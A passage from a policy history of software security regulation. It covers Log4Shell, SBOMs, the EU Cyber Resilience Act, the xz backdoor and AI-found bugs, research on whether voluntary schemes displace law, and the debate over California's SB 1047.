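Seven months later the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. Log4j replaced certain codes in these records with information from elsewhere. An attacker could type such a code into any input the program recorded, such as a username box, and Log4j would fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

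The volunteers who maintained Log4j published a fix quickly, but many organisations didn't know which of their systems contained it. Google found that the flaw affected more than 35,000 packages in the main public collection of Java code. Over 80 per cent of them included Log4j through another component, so their developers might never have chosen it. One federal department told a government review board that it had spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw.

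### What Washington took from voluntary practice

Most of the conditions in Biden's order came from existing practice. One was the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components inside a program. With an SBOM for each product, an organisation can search the lists for Log4j instead of inspecting every system. The Commerce Department had been working with companies on the idea since 2018. When it set the minimum contents of an SBOM in July 2021, it accepted formats that industry already used, including SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security nonprofit OWASP.

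The order also directed NIST, the federal standards institute, to publish guidance on secure development. NIST's framework, finished in February 2022, covers practices such as protecting the system that builds a program, testing code and responding to reports of flaws. It refers throughout to guides that industry groups had already written, including one from the Business Software Alliance, which had argued against liability.

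In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose makers had attested that they followed NIST's practices. The attestation form appeared in March 2024. The chief executive or a deputy had to sign it, and a false statement could lead to prosecution. But nobody had to check the answers, and suppliers only had to provide an SBOM if an agency asked for one. The policy codified the practices only weakly, much like the early American rules on DNA screening, which also relied on the supplier's word.

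### The American retreat

In March 2023 the Biden administration went further and asked Congress for a liability law. Its national cybersecurity strategy proposed to stop software makers with market power from using contracts to escape all liability. Companies that followed good practice would have a safe harbour from lawsuits, drawing on NIST's framework, and developers of open-source components would not be liable. Voluntary practice could therefore have supplied the standard of care that earlier reformers had struggled to define, but no bill along these lines advanced in Congress.

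In May 2024 the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched a voluntary Secure by Design pledge. Sixty-eight companies signed at first, and more than 250 had done so within a year. They promised to make a good-faith effort over twelve months towards seven goals, such as reducing the use of default passwords and getting more customers to install security fixes. The pledge had no penalties, and companies chose how to measure their own progress. It didn't displace a liability law, because one was already unlikely with Republicans controlling the House of Representatives. Two of the officials who led the programme left the agency in April 2025.

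In January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden signed an order that would have made suppliers submit evidence with their attestation forms and had CISA check a sample of them. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, and the White House called them a burdensome accounting exercise. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the attestation requirement itself. Each agency now decides whether to ask for the form or for an SBOM.

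Trump removed the provisions that would have tested whether the forms were true, although the White House was right that a signed form is poor evidence that a program is secure. The scheme rested on presidential orders, so a new president could dismantle it without Congress. SBOM requirements lasted longer where a statute backed them. A December 2022 law, still in force, requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to give regulators an SBOM before they can sell a new device.

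### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union passed a general software security law, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), two years after the European Commission proposed it in September 2022. The process began before Log4Shell, though Log4Shell may have added urgency. The Act's preamble cites calls for such rules in a strategy of December 2020 and a parliamentary resolution of June 2021.

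The Act covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that connect to a device or network. It leaves out medical devices, cars and aircraft equipment, which have their own rules, and most online services that aren't part of a product. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, meaning anyone who markets a product under their own name.

Before a company can sell a baby monitor with a phone app, for example, it must assess the risks, remove any known flaws that attackers could exploit and make the default settings secure. It must take reasonable care that components made by others, including free ones, don't make the monitor insecure. It must also compile an SBOM and keep a technical file for inspectors. Then it can attach the CE mark, which European law already requires on toys and many other goods. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but baby monitors are on a list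 of "important" products, so their makers must either follow an official standard or pay an outside assessor.

After the sale, the company must supply free security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the reporting deadlines in its factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A single online form sends each report to ENISA and the national emergency-response teams concerned. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the form was in operation by mid-September.

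| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents, including for products already on sale |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, but only for products that go on sale from then on or that change substantially |

If burglars are using an old baby monitor to spy on houses, its maker must therefore tell the authorities. The Act doesn't require the maker to fix the monitor, even after 2027, unless the product changes substantially from then on. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

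The Act also creates a new legal category, the open-source steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use but aren't its manufacturers. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, is an obvious example. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. They are exempt from fines for any breach, and they can't attach the CE mark.

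### How open-source groups changed the text

The first draft, the European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), had no category for open-source stewards. It dealt with open source in a single paragraph of its preamble, which exempted free software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". But it counted charging for technical support as a sign of commercial activity, and many nonprofit projects fund themselves this way. In October 2022 the Internet Society's *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022) warned that even the distribution of FreeBSD might need an outside assessment.

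Developers also couldn't tell who would count as the manufacturer. Marta Rybczyńska, a security specialist, asked whether it was the person who published a release, the one who had written the most code, or all the maintainers together (Rybczyńska (2023), in *The European Cyber Resilience Act*). She estimated that an outside security assessment usually cost tens of thousands of euros, which most projects couldn't pay. But she thought most of the security requirements were generally accepted good practice.

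In April 2023 a group of foundations told EU institutions that their community had been "underrepresented" in the drafting of the Cyber Resilience Act, although open source made up more than 70 per cent of the software in European digital products (Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023)). The signatories included the European arm of the Linux Foundation and several national associations of open-source businesses. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-sharing site, asked legislators to exempt open-source software that nobody makes money from (GitHub's *Partnering with EU policymakers to ensure the Cyber Resilience Act works*).

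The text became worse for open-source projects before it improved. By July 2023 a European Parliament committee wanted to treat regular donations from companies as a sign of commercial activity, and to treat a project as commercial if company employees were its main contributors and controlled what went into the code. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* warned that projects would respond by turning away contributors from companies. It also objected to the 24-hour reporting deadline, because reports of unfixed flaws could leak and help attackers.

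| Issue | Commission draft, 2022 | Parliament committee, July 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Not mentioned | Regular gifts from companies suggest commercial activity | Allowed if there is no intention to make a profit |
| Paid support | A sign of commercial activity | A sign of it, unless the fee only covers costs | The same as the committee's version |
| Developers employed by companies | Not mentioned | Usually commercial if they control the code | Doesn't make a project commercial by itself |
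| Foundations | No separate category | No separate category in the open-source clauses | Stewards, with light duties and no fines |
| Sites that host code | Not mentioned | Mostly exempt | Exempt unless they supply the software commercially |
| Exploited flaws | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours, but authorities may delay passing it on |

The foundations and GitHub got most of what they wanted except on the deadline. The final Act treats free software that its makers don't monetise as non-commercial, which is close to GitHub's proposed wording. Stewards' duties also shrank during the negotiations. The Dutch developer Bert Hubert wrote in ds9a.nl's *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* that an earlier version would have made stewards test the software and fix flaws "without delay". He later added a note that the December 2023 agreement appeared to have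 dealt with most of his concerns.

Lobbying probably deserves much of the credit, because the final preamble addresses the objections almost one by one. It specifies, for example, that publishing regular releases doesn't make a project commercial, a worry Rybczyńska had raised. In *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments*, the legal scholar Lucas Lasota writes that joint action by free-software groups "galvanised broad changes". He has worked for one of those groups, the Free Software Foundation Europe, so he isn't a neutral judge. National governments had also taken a friendlier position by the summer of 2023, and GitHub preferred their version to Parliament's. Large companies were lobbying too. On 11 July four industry associations, including the Business Software Alliance, sent their own list of changes, according to FOSS Force's *Bad News for Open Source*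 (2023).

The foundations could do this partly because of what the industry had built in the years without regulation. The Linux Foundation and its peers had staff, money from member companies and some standing with officials, so they could follow a two-year European negotiation more easily than thousands of scattered volunteers could. They asked for changes that would keep the law from burdening the wrong people, and didn't use the voluntary schemes to argue that it was unnecessary. Their work strengthened the law modestly by improving its design, although nobody can be sure the law would have failed without them.

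### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act lets officials fine a careless company but doesn't provide compensation for its victims. The EU addressed compensation by revising its 1985 product liability rules. The new directive makes even a careful manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product. It also states that software is a product, whether people download it or use it online, which had long been in doubt. A missing security update can count as a defect, and a company can't use its licence terms to avoid liability. The House of Lords committee had asked for much of this in 2007.

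The clinic in the earlier example would still get nothing for its $400,000 loss, because only individuals can claim. Its patients couldn't claim for a leak of their records alone, because the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of personal data. The patient whose drug pump an intruder tampered with would have a strong claim, and the manufacturer couldn't reduce her compensation by arguing that a criminal was also to blame.

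The directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a free component into a product and the component causes harm, the company is liable and the volunteer who wrote it isn't. This avoids Alan Cox's objection about dividing responsibility among programmers who share code, because liability depends only on who sells the finished product.

The directive binds governments, which must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive to sue a private company. The new rules apply only to products that go on sale after that date, so the first important judgments are probably years away.

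### Who maintains the components?

People who worked on voluntary tools have good reason to think their work made the European law practical. A modern product can contain thousands of components, too many for any company to investigate by hand. In *Global Cyber Policy*, a series of posts from the Open Source Security Foundation, Madalin Neag argues that existing tools already produce most of the evidence a manufacturer needs. SPDX and CycloneDX list the components, SLSA records how they were built, Sigstore shows who signed them, and Scorecard checks whether a project follows good security practices. The foundation promotes these tools, so it has an interest in presenting them as important. But the Act requires SBOMs "in a commonly used and machine-readable format", and legislators could hardly have required that if no such formats existed.

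Neag also insists that information from a project is not a guarantee. A maintainer who publishes a security policy has described how the project works, and the manufacturer still has to judge whether that is good enough. If companies treated such information as a promise, volunteers would have a reason to stop publishing it.

The Act can also be read as having very little to do with open source. It regulates products and the companies that sell them. It exempts most free software, which spares maintainers a burden, but it sets up no fund and doesn't require companies to pay for the upkeep of the components their products depend on. A company worried about a free component can patch its own copy, switch to another component, buy a supported version from a firm such as Red Hat, or run an automatic scan and file the results. The original maintainer need not receive any money in any of these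 cases.

The SBOM doesn't help maintainers much either. The company keeps it in its technical file, shows it to regulators on request, and decides whether customers see it. The maintainer of a small library may never find out that it is inside a million baby monitors. The SBOM also has to list only the components that the manufacturer uses directly. In most of the Java packages that Google examined after Log4Shell, Log4j was an indirect dependency.

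This criticism is right about money. Hubert had suggested letting companies meet their duty of care by joining industry groups that pay to audit and improve open-source projects. Legislators instead gave the Commission the power to set up voluntary schemes for attesting that free software is secure. Others may pay for those attestations, but no company has to. The Act does help maintainers by requiring manufacturers to tell them about any flaw they find in a component and to share any fix they have written. Before the Act, many companies repaired their own copies without telling anyone.

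Politicians may also assume the Act has dealt with open-source security and lose interest in paying for maintenance. The law would then displace other kinds of help. This hasn't clearly happened. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022, pays developers to maintain important projects, but it is a national programme that did not result from the Act.

### The xz backdoor

An attack in 2024 showed how much depends on tired individuals. The xz project makes a free file-compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Collin, who had written openly about his mental health, gradually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish new versions.

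In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door. On many Linux systems it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, and published his findings on 29 March. The bad version had reached only a few test and fast-moving editions of Linux, and most servers never installed it.

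The new security tools would have given limited protection. A signature would have confirmed that one of the project's maintainers had approved the release, and an SBOM would have listed xz as an ordinary component. Provenance records might have helped, because part of the malicious code was in the release files but missing from the public source code, though an attacker with Jia Tan's authority could have looked for another route. The top level of Google's SLSA scheme called for two people to review every change, which would have been difficult for xz because it barely had two maintainers.

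The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't have done much more than the tools to stop the xz attack. The Act's light duties for stewards apply only to organisations, and two individuals ran xz, so nobody would have owed them. A company checking xz with reasonable care would have found regular updates and no known flaws. The attack used fake accounts to exploit a shortage of maintainers, which neither the tools nor the Act addresses.

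### AI-found bugs and the people who fix them

AI has since made flaws much easier to find. In January 2026 OpenSSL, whose code had contained the Heartbleed bug, fixed twelve vulnerabilities in one day. An AI system run by the security company AISLE had found all of them, and some had been in the code since the 1990s.

At first, many maintainers received more fake vulnerability reports than real ones. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He said that more than 15 per cent of the reports curl received had once described real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5 per cent in 2025 as people submitted convincing but false reports written by chatbots. He stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

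Then the reports improved, but there were many more of them to handle. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in the spring that they had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. In April Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of them by then. Other people can use AI systems to find the same flaws, so a long queue of unfixed bugs is dangerous.

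Well-funded projects can cope with the flaws that AI finds. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, fixed 271 flaws found by Anthropic's model in a single new version of Firefox. Smaller projects depend on donations, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups along with its announcement. As with the Core Infrastructure Initiative after Heartbleed, companies decide how much to give and when to stop.

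The European reporting duty doesn't cover most of these discoveries, since it applies only when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The duty to report flaws in components to their maintainers will matter more. From December 2027 every manufacturer selling in the EU will have a legal reason to scan the free software in its products, probably with AI, and to tell the maintainers what it finds. Manufacturers that also write fixes will save the maintainers some work, but somebody will still have to check each fix before adding it to the code.

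## Models and experiments on whether voluntary action weakens support for law

The three histories suggest that voluntary action sometimes held back a law, but they can't prove it. Economists have modeled when a voluntary scheme should have this effect. Other researchers have run experiments in which only some participants read about a voluntary scheme before all of them say how much regulation they want.

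### Why companies volunteer

Campaigning for a law takes time and money, because people have to learn about the problem, find others who care and lobby officials, usually against better-organised companies. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, showed how companies can take advantage of this. In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law, and if they do, both sides lobby.

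Suppose the residents of a region value each tonne of pollution cut at $1 million. A $4 million campaign would win them a law that cuts 10 tonnes, leaving them $6 million better off. But if the companies cut 6 tonnes before anyone campaigns, a law would add only 4 tonnes, worth exactly what the campaign costs. The residents would then gain nothing by campaigning, and the companies would avoid both a political fight and the last 4 tonnes of cuts.

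The residents are $6 million better off either way here. In the full model they can gain from voluntary cuts, because companies get only partial credit for those cuts when the law sets its standard. If each tonne cut voluntarily takes three-quarters of a tonne off what the law would demand, then after a voluntary cut of 6 tonnes a law would still require another 5.5, and a campaign would be worth its cost. The companies have to cut 8 tonnes to prevent a campaign, which leaves the residents $2 million better off than the law would.

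| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary cut that prevents it | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | None | Nothing, because nobody would campaign anyway |
| $7 million | 4 tonnes | Volunteer |
| $4 million | 8 tonnes | Volunteer |
| $1 million | 12 tonnes | Probably fight the bill, which would demand only 10 |

As campaigning gets cheaper, companies therefore make residents better offers up to a point, then stop making any. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues warn that governments may do harm by subsidising consumer groups. They add that each company would prefer its competitors to make the cuts, so an industry that coordinates can prevent a law in more situations than one that doesn't.

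The reassuring part of this result holds only if voluntary cuts are permanent, as they might be if a company has rebuilt its factory. Residents who settle for 8 tonnes do badly if the companies can start polluting again once public interest fades. AI companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but nobody could withdraw PGP after its release.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release American law didn't limit. Releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, after Congress required companies to report the amounts, which made campaigning easier. Companies released less per dollar of goods in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, even after the researchers allowed for any effect of pollution on membership. This suggests that companies clean up when they expect regulation. It doesn't show that cleaning up prevented regulation,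 because there is no record of the laws that campaigners decided not to seek.

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of the same chemicals to half of 1988 levels by 1995, with no penalty for failing. Innes and Sam (2008) studied how volunteering for this programme affected officials' enforcement of environmental law. Enforcement is closer to government behaviour than an opinion survey is, but it concerns only rules that already exist.

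*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Georgy Egorov and Bard Harstad, models activists who can organise boycotts. When no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and the activists gain while the companies lose. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent regulation, and they gain while the activists lose. Pressuring companies directly therefore makes sense while policy is stalled. But activists may not notice when the stall ends, and concessions that were the best they could get during it may later help a company avoid stronger rules.

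### When a label competes with a law

Heyes and Maxwell's model fits activists better because an environmental group runs the voluntary scheme. The group awards a label to cleaner products, and customers pay more for them. Meanwhile, a world environmental organisation proposes a minimum standard, and companies that don't meet it can't sell. The more the standard would cost the industry, the harder the industry fights it and the less likely the standard is to take effect.

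Suppose the industry earns $100 million with no scheme, $110 million with only the label and $70 million with only the compulsory standard. Without a label, the standard would cost the industry $30 million. If activists have already secured the label, and it would have to close once the standard took effect, the industry would lose $40 million, so it would fight the standard harder.

If the label can continue alongside the standard, as a mark for products that exceed the minimum, and adds $6 million to profits, the industry earns $76 million under the standard. The standard then reduces its profits by $34 million, compared with $40 million when the two schemes excluded each other. Heyes and Maxwell even conclude that opposition falls below what it would have been with no label at all. That requires the label to add more to profits alongside the standard than it does alone, which here means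 more than $10 million, and their proof doesn't establish this. Customers who already trust every product on the shelf might pay less for an extra mark. It is safer to conclude that a voluntary scheme does less harm to a law's chances of passing if the scheme can continue beside the law.

The label also favours regulation in another way: because it still does some good if the proposal fails, the world organisation can risk proposing a stricter one. Heyes and Maxwell find that this effect may or may not outweigh the industry's extra resistance when the label and the standard exclude each other. They find that the label always improves the expected result when it can operate alongside the standard, although for an industry that resists, this finding relies on the same doubtful step.

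Do Not Track was close to the either-or case, because officials discussed it as a possible alternative to regulation. The European software law lets voluntary action and regulation work together, since manufacturers can use voluntary formats for listing components to meet a legal duty. Activists don't fully control which happens, because a trade association may tell legislators that a tool makes a law unnecessary even if activists designed it to work beside that law.

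### What people want after reading about a voluntary scheme

The best experimental evidence comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz. They surveyed three groups that might ask for environmental rules: members of the public, government officials, and 2,374 people affiliated with Audubon, an American bird-conservation group. They varied whether people learned of a voluntary scheme, how much the scheme required and how many companies had joined, and scored people's support for strict government rules from 0 to 100.

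| Group | Support with no voluntary scheme | Support when the whole industry joined a strong scheme | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | 49 | 20 |
| Public | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Officials | 39 | 28 | 11 |

Hearing about the scheme reduced the Audubon affiliates' support to about the level of members of the public who had not heard of any scheme. Surprisingly, the most committed group moved furthest. They had the most support to lose, but their support also fell by a larger proportion, 29 per cent against the public's 20 per cent. People who follow an issue closely may care more about results than about who achieves them, so an industry-wide scheme may give them much of what they want. Professional campaigners might be harder to satisfy than the many people who join a bird-conservation group because they care about birds.

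Weak schemes also reduced support for strict rules, as long as every company took part. Even strong schemes made little difference when only half the companies joined. Partial membership leaves some companies polluting as before, and a law is the obvious way to deal with them. Similarly, in the DNA industry, companies that screened their orders eventually asked for a rule to bind the ones that didn't.

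An experiment like this can isolate the effect of the scheme because it randomly assigns who reads about it. But respondents heard no criticism of the scheme. In a real debate, an environmental group would tell them that it was weak or that companies had broken earlier promises. Respondents also had no time to watch the scheme fail, as Do Not Track's supporters did. The falls of 10 to 20 points are therefore probably larger than a real scheme would cause, at least where somebody is campaigning against it.

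*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, by David Dana and Janice Nadler, found the opposite effect in two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Announcing that companies had changed their practices could increase public support for a law requiring the same thing, though the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that the announcement draws attention to a problem that people hadn't thought of as needing a law.

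The two sets of results may fit together, because the researchers asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about a law that would make everyone do what some companies already did. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary scheme. A scheme could plausibly make it easier to require its own practices by law (codification) and harder to require anything stricter (displacement). The experiments also differed in other ways, including the topic and the participants' politics, so this is a guess that needs a direct test.

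### Recycling and carbon taxes

Climate campaigners similarly worry that individuals who recycle or save energy at home may feel they have done their share and lose interest in laws.

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) reports survey experiments in Japan, where households had saved electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. People who had just reported their own efforts to save electricity were less likely to support a carbon tax. Werfel's explanation was that thinking about those efforts made people feel that enough progress had been made.

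Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown reported a similar effect in New Zealand in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022). According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, they surveyed 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks", which are small rural properties. Owners who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste were less supportive of climate measures such as higher petrol and diesel prices. Their support for killing pests to protect wildlife was less affected.

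The policies in both studies would have cost respondents money, which may matter a great deal. In *Moderating spillover*, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, such as when the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals and not on industry. Somebody who has already paid to insulate a house may reasonably resent paying again through a fuel tax.

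Even this limited effect doesn't always appear. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?* summarises three surveys from 2021 and 2022, covering almost 6,000 American adults in total. Reminding people of what they had done for the climate made them more likely to think they had already taken enough action, much as Werfel would expect. But it also made them think of themselves more as environmentalists, and they remained just as willing to act with others. Even so, support rose for a carbon tax that companies would pay and didn't change for one that individuals would pay.

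All of these experiments measured opinions soon after a reminder. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* analyses a survey that questioned 2,778 Australians every year from 2021 to 2024. In any one year, people who did more for the climate at home also did more with others and supported climate policy more strongly. Anyone who worries about the climate is likely to do all three, so Omid Ghasemi and colleagues also compared each person with their own usual behaviour. They found little sign that people who did more than usual at home one year campaigned either more or less the next.

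In UNSW's *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either* (2026), Ben Newell, one of the researchers, says the results contradict "the strongest version" of the argument that recycling is a distraction. They also give little support to the hope that small changes at home lead to activism. Anthropocene Magazine's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) adds the condition that nobody should present small actions as the whole solution. A company that tells customers to measure their carbon footprints may be doing that, but the survey didn't test such messages.

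The Australian survey is better evidence of what happens over several years than a one-off experiment, but it can't rule out all other causes. Support for policy and collective action both fell slightly over the period while behaviour at home stayed about the same, which suggests that something other than household habits caused the declines.

### Opinion on rules for AI

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for AI rules and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied independently in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature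 affected people's choices.

People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They preferred governments over companies as regulators by only about three points. This preference appeared in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, but Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred that companies regulate themselves. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference between governments and companies. When people rated proposals separately, those that put companies in charge still scored above the midpoint. Most people seem to want AI regulated and to care less about who does it, so a convincing voluntary scheme might satisfy them.

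American polls show a much stronger preference for compulsory rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026 preferred required review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led standards by 62 per cent to 24. The institute is an advocacy group, and its question about safety standards mentioned preventing AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, which probably raised support for them. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* notes that President Trump signed an executive order relying on AI developers to volunteer eight days before the survey began.

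Different methods explain part of the gap between three points and 43. The institute asked voters directly whether review should be voluntary or required. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents judged whole proposals, so a preference for government could be outweighed by a stronger preference for safety. Legislators also consider whole proposals, so their experiment is probably the better guide to how much voters would mind if a safety bill left companies in charge.

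Other polls show the same general direction of opinion as the institute's. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 65 per cent of 1,330 American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey in which 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. In the same survey, 43 per cent said that industry-drafted rules mainly benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent said they mainly protect the public.

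This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that voluntary measures weaken support for AI laws. The polls measure what people want, not how they react once they believe companies have dealt with the problem. Audubon affiliates also strongly supported strict rules at first, but their support fell by almost a third after they read about one voluntary scheme.

The AI Policy Institute's survey came closest to testing this effect in its polling on data centres. Fifty-seven per cent of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no rules specific to AI, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative came with compulsory safeguards. The milder measure therefore reduced support for the strictest one, much as the voluntary schemes did in Malhotra and colleagues' experiment. But the survey didn't test whether a company's promise would have the same effect as compulsory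 safeguards.

### What applies to tools that activists build

In Malhotra and colleagues' experiment, the companies that caused a problem offered to fix it. Cypherpunks, biologists and open-source developers mostly hadn't caused the problems they were trying to fix, which could make their tools either more or less likely to displace a law.

People are more likely to find a tool reassuring if they trust its maker. The suspicion of industry in Verasight's survey should make people slow to accept that a company's scheme is enough. A nonprofit that gives away screening software or certificates attracts less of that suspicion, so its work could be more effective at persuading people that a law is unnecessary. Heyes and Maxwell assume that customers believe the environmental group's label. It is not known whether the public would react this way to an activists' tool, but a fairly inexpensive experiment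 could test it by describing the same scheme to everyone and changing only who runs it.

Voluntary action is less likely to weaken support for law when it covers only part of an industry. Activists can rarely sign up every company, and schemes that half the companies joined did little to reduce support for rules. Few people ever used PGP, so it's hard to see how it could have convinced anyone that privacy was no longer a problem. The risk is greater when a few large companies adopt a tool for all their users, as WhatsApp did with the Signal protocol, or when a handful of suppliers has most of the market, as in DNA synthesis.

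The climate studies provide little evidence about the loss of skilled people. Recycling takes a few minutes and leaves time to write to a member of parliament, but building a tool can take years. The Australian survey shows that ordinary people don't generally substitute voluntary action for political action, but it wasn't designed to measure the effect of a few dozen specialists changing jobs.

The cypherpunks fit these theories worst of all, since for them a tool that made a law less likely had succeeded.

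The experiments and polls all measure opinion rather than the number of laws passed. In 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted binding rules on AI while Congress was still arguing over drafts. If majorities that large don't produce a law, a 10-point fall in public support may not be what prevents one. The 11-point fall among officials is more worrying, because officials help write and enforce rules and there are far fewer of them to persuade. In Heyes and Maxwell's model, industry resists a law because the voluntary scheme has made defeating it more profitable. This can happen without any change in public opinion, so a survey of voters would not detect it.

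## Stalled AI legislation and the case for building defences, 2023–2026

In the summer of 2023, many people who feared a catastrophe from AI wanted governments to require developers to get a license before training the most powerful models. That August, Helen Toner, a policy researcher then on OpenAI's board, helped run two workshops on how licensing might work. Toner (2025) recalls in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* that the workshops ended with the conclusion that licensing wasn't feasible, at least for the time being. The proposal faded before any legislature voted on it.

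Advocates then backed a narrower bill in California. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have let companies train models without asking anyone. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to versions that somebody had spent more than $10 million adapting. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, describe its main duties. Developers would have had to:

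- publish a written safety and security protocol and put it into practice
- keep the ability to shut down any model still under their control
- take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling catastrophes, such as a chemical attack or the sabotage of a power grid
- hire an outside auditor and submit a statement of compliance every year

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned of risks as serious as human extinction. Opposition grew over the summer, but the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

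Opponents called the bill alarmist and said it would hurt Californian companies and developers of open models, and intrude on national security, which is a federal matter. Supporters replied that most big developers had already promised much of what it required, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so the law would only make their promises binding. The objections that Kohler and Klaus list don't include the claim that voluntary commitments made a law unnecessary, so there is little sign here that those commitments displaced legislation. If anything, the bill suffered because there were too few established practices to write into law. Critics of the audits complained that auditors would be holding companies to best practices that nobody had yet worked out.

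In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought it could give the public "a false sense of security". Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was friendlier to the bill and didn't think it threatened open-source developers. But he made a similar criticism in *d/acc* (2025), calling it "overfitted to the present-day situation". His example was DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones on a training budget of about $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but even several times as much would have been far below the bill's cost threshold.

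This is a good argument for a different threshold but a weaker one for having no law, because the most expensive models were also the most likely to have new and untested abilities. Kohler and Klaus add that companies already have a duty of reasonable care under negligence law, so the bill mainly spelled out what that duty required. A victim of a catastrophe would at least have a physical injury to sue over, unlike the clinic that lost money to hackers. But a lawsuit comes after the disaster, and few companies could pay for damage on that scale.

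The stall in California lasted a year, until Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, but in Washington it lasted longer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add something similar to the annual defence bill also failed. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states.

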